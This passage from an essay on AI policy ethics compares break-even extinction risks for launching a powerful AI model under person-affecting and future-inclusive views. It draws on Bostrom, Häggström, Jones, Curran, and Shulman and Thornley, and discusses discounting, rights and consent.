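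The wording of her appointment matters most for extinction. If her instructions used the Maastricht definition of future generations, she could speak for Ines but not for people whom extinction would prevent from being born. The instructions should therefore also ask her to speak for the survival of humanity, which she could do without claiming to represent Ruth.

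## How counting future people changes the acceptable risk

Suppose the company's assessors conclude that releasing the model carries a 20 per cent chance of human extinction. They could judge whether that is too high by comparing it with the *break-even risk*, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value. If the actual risk is lower, going ahead gives the better result on average. The break-even risk depends on whose lives the assessors count, and including future people can lower it from 97 per cent to almost zero.

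### Bostrom's calculation for living people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence if only those who already exist matter. This focus surprised some readers because much of his earlier work stressed how many people could live in the far future. He argues that delay is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

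Bostrom takes the average living person to have 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a failure risk of *p*, launching therefore gives (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy as long as *p* is below about 97 per cent.

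The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. With the same 20-year gain, Hanna, who may have 80 years left, would break even at 20 per cent, while a woman of 85 with six years left would break even at 77 per cent. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally do better from an early launch than young and comfortable people.

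He then allows for waiting. Safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, launching at once is best. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than a living person's chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch. The table gives Bostrom's results when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year.

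| Risk if launched today | Counting life-years only | With 3% discounting | Also making life after launch twice as good | Also giving extra years diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Launch at once | Wait 1.1 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 8.4 years |
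| 95% | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 17.4 years | Wait 12.8 years | Wait 14.1 years |

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. Under many settings it is then best to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

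Bostrom calls his approach *person-affecting*, meaning it considers only the interests of existing people. He leaves an impersonal analysis, which would include everyone who might ever live, for later work. He writes that his person-affecting analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### What the critics object to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer is an inadequate defence, because Bostrom chose to publish the case for existing people now and postpone the rest to a future that a premature launch might prevent. Häggström also objects that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, including his own concern for future generations. He suspects that an ordinary person would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000.

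Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected there on similar grounds that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity might well have died out long ago.

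Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. This is a fair defence of the method, but Habryka noted that some of the paper's conclusions, such as the comparison with surgery, appear without a reminder that they depend on ignoring future generations.

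Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. Habryka cited nuclear waste policies that plan for hundreds of years, and said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter mentioned falling birth rates and a survey whose respondents, when asked directly about human extinction, did not judge it uniquely bad.

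However, even modest concern for later generations would make a large difference. One reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that living people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at the end of the wait would be about 6 per cent instead of 19, and living people could still expect 1,008 years of life.

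### Adding future people to the calculation

A simple model shows what happens if future people count directly. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Each living person can expect *L*₁ years if the launch succeeds and *L*₀ years if nobody ever launches, which carries no risk. Let *f* be the number of future life-years counted for each living person. These years are lost if humanity dies out, and otherwise they are the same whether or not anyone launches. Going ahead and holding back are equally good when:

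(1 − *p*)(*L*₁ + *f*) = *L*₀ + *f*

Solving for *p* gives the break-even risk, (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ + *f*). The table uses Bostrom's values of 40 years for *L*₀ and 1,400 years for *L*₁, and assumes 8 billion living people and future lives of 70 years.

| Future people counted | Future life-years per living person (*f*) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% |
| 10 billion, about as many as will be born this century | 87.5 | 91% |
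| 130 billion, or 1,000 years of births at the present rate | About 1,140 | 54% |
| A million for each living person | 70 million | 0.002% |

Counting everyone who will be born this century barely changes the acceptable risk, because the living people in Bostrom's analysis stand to gain so much. The acceptable risk falls to about one in 50,000 if we count a million future people for each living person. But that is 8,000 trillion future people, and at the present birth rate it would take more than 60 million years for them all to be born.

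Counting the people born this century makes more difference when the living have less to gain from success. If success gave the living 60 more years of life instead of 40, counting 10 billion future people would lower the break-even risk from 33 per cent to about 14 per cent.

The model treats every year of life as equally good and includes only two outcomes of a launch, success or extinction. A commenter on LessWrong worried about a third, in which a few powerful people control the AI and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. Under this model, that would count as a success if people lived for 1,400 years. The model also leaves out other dangers to humanity, some of which a successful launch might reduce. Finally, it assumes that future people gain nothing from AI and that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, and these two simplifications matter even more than the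 others.

### If future people benefit too

Suppose a successful launch would let everyone born later live 35 times as long, as it does for the living in Bostrom's model. The break-even risk would then be 97 per cent however many future people we counted. Concern for future people would no longer be a reason for caution, because they would have as much to gain from the launch as the living.

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, found a similar effect in a model of growth and extinction risk. A planner adds up the well-being of everyone, including people born later, and accepts AI if the one-off risk of extinction is below some cut-off. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but doesn't lengthen lives, the cut-off depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If each doubling of income adds roughly the same amount of well-being, the cut-off is about 35 per cent.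 On the more cautious assumption that well-being has an upper limit that rich people approach fairly soon, it is about 5 per cent, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7 per cent.

Longer lives do not lose value in this way, because Jones measures them in the same units as the loss from extinction. If AI also halved the death rate, extending lives from 100 years to 200, the cut-off for acceptable risk with infinite wealth would rise from 7 to 30 per cent. When he gave the future more weight, the cut-off rose to 91 per cent with the longer lives but fell to 3 per cent without them. Without them, it approaches zero as the planner stops discounting.

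This assumes that if people refuse the gamble, later generations will go on dying at the old rate forever, with no other way to lengthen their lives and no second chance to build AI more safely. That is hard to believe over a few centuries, let alone millions of years. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and that his model leaves this out. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses, and corrected code released in August 2025 shows that pausing is best in some cases.

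### Waiting instead of never launching

Counting future people matters much more when the launch can be delayed. Suppose again that safety work cuts the company's 20 per cent risk by a tenth each year, to about 7 per cent after ten years. On Bostrom's figures, launching today gives each living person 1,120 expected years. Waiting ten years gives about 1,023, because more than a fifth of the people now living die before the launch. If only the living count, waiting is a mistake, because each of them loses 97 years on average.

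But waiting also adds 13 percentage points to the chance that later generations will exist. This outweighs the loss to the living once there are about 740 future life-years for each living person. If future people live for 70 years, reaching that threshold takes 85 billion of them. If a successful launch lets them live 1,400 years too, it takes only about 4.2 billion, or 33 years of births.

Longer lives for future people therefore favour launching when the alternative is never to launch, because future people would otherwise miss out on them. They have the opposite effect when the alternative is to launch later. Future people then get the longer lives either way if humanity survives, so the chance of survival matters most to them. A company deciding when to release a model is usually making this second kind of choice, provided that waiting lowers the risk.

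### Reasons to give future people less weight

*Discounting* means giving a future harm or benefit less weight because it comes later. American agencies use annual rates of between 2 and 7 per cent when they compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Part of the justification is that money spent on one project could earn a return elsewhere. Another part is *pure time preference*, caring less about well-being simply because it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as 84 deaths 150 years from now, so the man who buried the bomb in 2026 could treat killing Mira in 2176 as a very small matter.

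The Maastricht Principles treat discounting the effects of present conduct on future generations as a form of discrimination. The philosopher Joseph Heath defended some pure time preference in work on climate policy that predates the Principles. He argued that the standard objections to it are weaker than most philosophers think, and that giving all future welfare equal weight has absurd or extremely radical implications if taken literally. For instance, if humanity may last for millions of years, people alive today might have to give up nearly everything to slightly improve the prospects of later generations.

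Heath is right that this is a serious problem, but discounting seems a poor solution because it also reduces the weight of a single, easily avoidable death like Mira's. Limiting how much people must sacrifice for others would protect the living without making her life count for less.

Discounting lets an assessor largely ignore the far future, but it also removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and his 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk counting only people now alive falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If people then went on being born at the present rate forever, their lives would add about 16 discounted years for each person now alive, and the break-even risk would be about 30 per cent.

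Giving future people a lower moral status until they exist, as Floris does, would also reduce *f*. He uses this lower status to reject *strong longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are what matters most about what we do now, though he still thinks respecting future people's rights is a key moral priority. In the simple model, a modest reduction would hardly matter if there are enough future people. With a million future people for each living one, giving each future person half weight raises the break-even risk only from 0.002 to 0.004 per cent.

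Uncertainty about whether future people will exist matters more and is easier to justify. If other dangers carry a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, we should expect about 1,000 more years of births, which makes the break-even risk 54 per cent. To justify counting a million future people for each living one, assessors would have to believe that humanity will probably become extremely safe or that the population will grow enormously.

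### Adding up small claims

The philosopher Emma Curran objects to adding up future people's claims. She argues that efforts to prevent catastrophes give each future person only an extremely weak claim to help, because any one effort is so unlikely to make a difference to them. If a programme lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, someone who would live 70 years has an expected gain of about 26 days. If the same money would save a living patient who will otherwise lose 40 years, many people think the patient comes first, however many small claims there are on the other side. They would also think it wrong to let someone die to cure any number of headaches.

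This objection is persuasive against large sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, but it is weaker when a company wants to impose a large risk. If a launch carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction, someone who would otherwise live 70 more years loses 14 of them in expectation, which is a serious loss. Ines clearly has a claim of this kind, though Ruth may not. The objection also does not apply to a duty to protect humanity's survival that is owed to no one in particular.

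### Why rights may forbid the calculation

People usually think of rights as limits on what others may do to someone for the sake of a greater total benefit. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. If Hanna has a right that nobody expose her to a serious risk of death without her agreement, the company cannot justify exposing her to that risk by showing that the average person gains.

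Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but surgery requires the patient's consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would raise her life expectancy. A company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone at once. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a total ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That would be far more democratic than leaving the decision to a company, but a majority can't normally waive other people's right to life, and future people would have no vote.

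A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested its calculation with a different bargain, in which 97 per cent of people die for certain and the rest live for 1,400 years. This gives the same expected years of life as launching superintelligence with a 97 per cent risk of extinction, and almost everyone would find it monstrous. But the bargain leaves survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the launch worse. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the bargain would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

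Respecting people's rights cannot mean avoiding every risk to them. Planes that fly over houses occasionally crash, for example. People generally accept such risks when they are very small, when nearly everyone benefits and when someone is responsible for keeping them low. A 20 per cent chance of killing everyone is far larger than the risks people accept on these terms. An assessor who takes rights seriously would therefore ask whether the risk is low enough to impose on people at all before calculating whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms.

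Patients who would die during a delay might reply that they have rights too. One commenter on LessWrong compared a government that blocks AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, while another said that delay only withholds a benefit. The surgeon comparison fits an ordinary medicine, because blocking a safe treatment wrongs the people who need it. But a patient's claim to treatment does not usually entitle them to have the hospital endanger everyone else to provide it.

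### What living people's interests already justify

The case for preventing catastrophes can start with people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century from AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent). On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

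Shulman and Thornley propose measures including AI safety research, better detection of new diseases and steps to prevent nuclear war, which would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. After ten years of discounting at 7 per cent, it is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits therefore exceed the cost even without counting people in other countries or people not yet born.

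The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley consider cautious, and they think 0.5 points is more likely. They made other cautious choices, such as using the lowest value for a life and the highest discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future people out of the calculation. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never meet outsiders, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much and that voters would accept them. They would still let governments pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could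 rebuild, if living people are willing to fund them.

This is a strong argument for spending more on safety, but a weaker one for giving up or delaying a technology that could greatly lengthen living people's lives. The $400 billion would cost the average American about $1,200 over ten years, while in Bostrom's model the average living person loses decades or centuries of life if the delay is long. Someone who counts only the living could agree with Shulman and Thornley about the spending and still favour an early launch.

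### When future people decide the result

For many decisions, a 20 per cent risk is too high even if the company counts only people alive today. On that basis, a model that makes offices more productive and adds a year to the average life has a break-even risk of about 2 per cent. Bostrom's very high figures depend on a launch that ends ageing, which a single release in December 2026 is unlikely to do by itself.

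If a launch would give people alive today 1,400 years of life, and the only alternative were never to launch, a 20 per cent risk would be worth taking for their sake. Counting future people who gained nothing from the launch would reverse that result only if there were more than about 617 billion of them, or nearly 4,800 years of births at the present rate. The decision would then depend on whether to count the far future and on how long humanity is likely to last. If the company could make the launch much safer by waiting, far fewer future people would justify the wait.

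Whether an assessor counts future people also determines the acceptable risk when the harm comes late, as with the buried bomb. If a model could cause extinction only after everyone alive in 2026 had died, an assessor who counted only those people's years of life would accept even a 100 per cent risk of extinction in return for the smallest benefit today.
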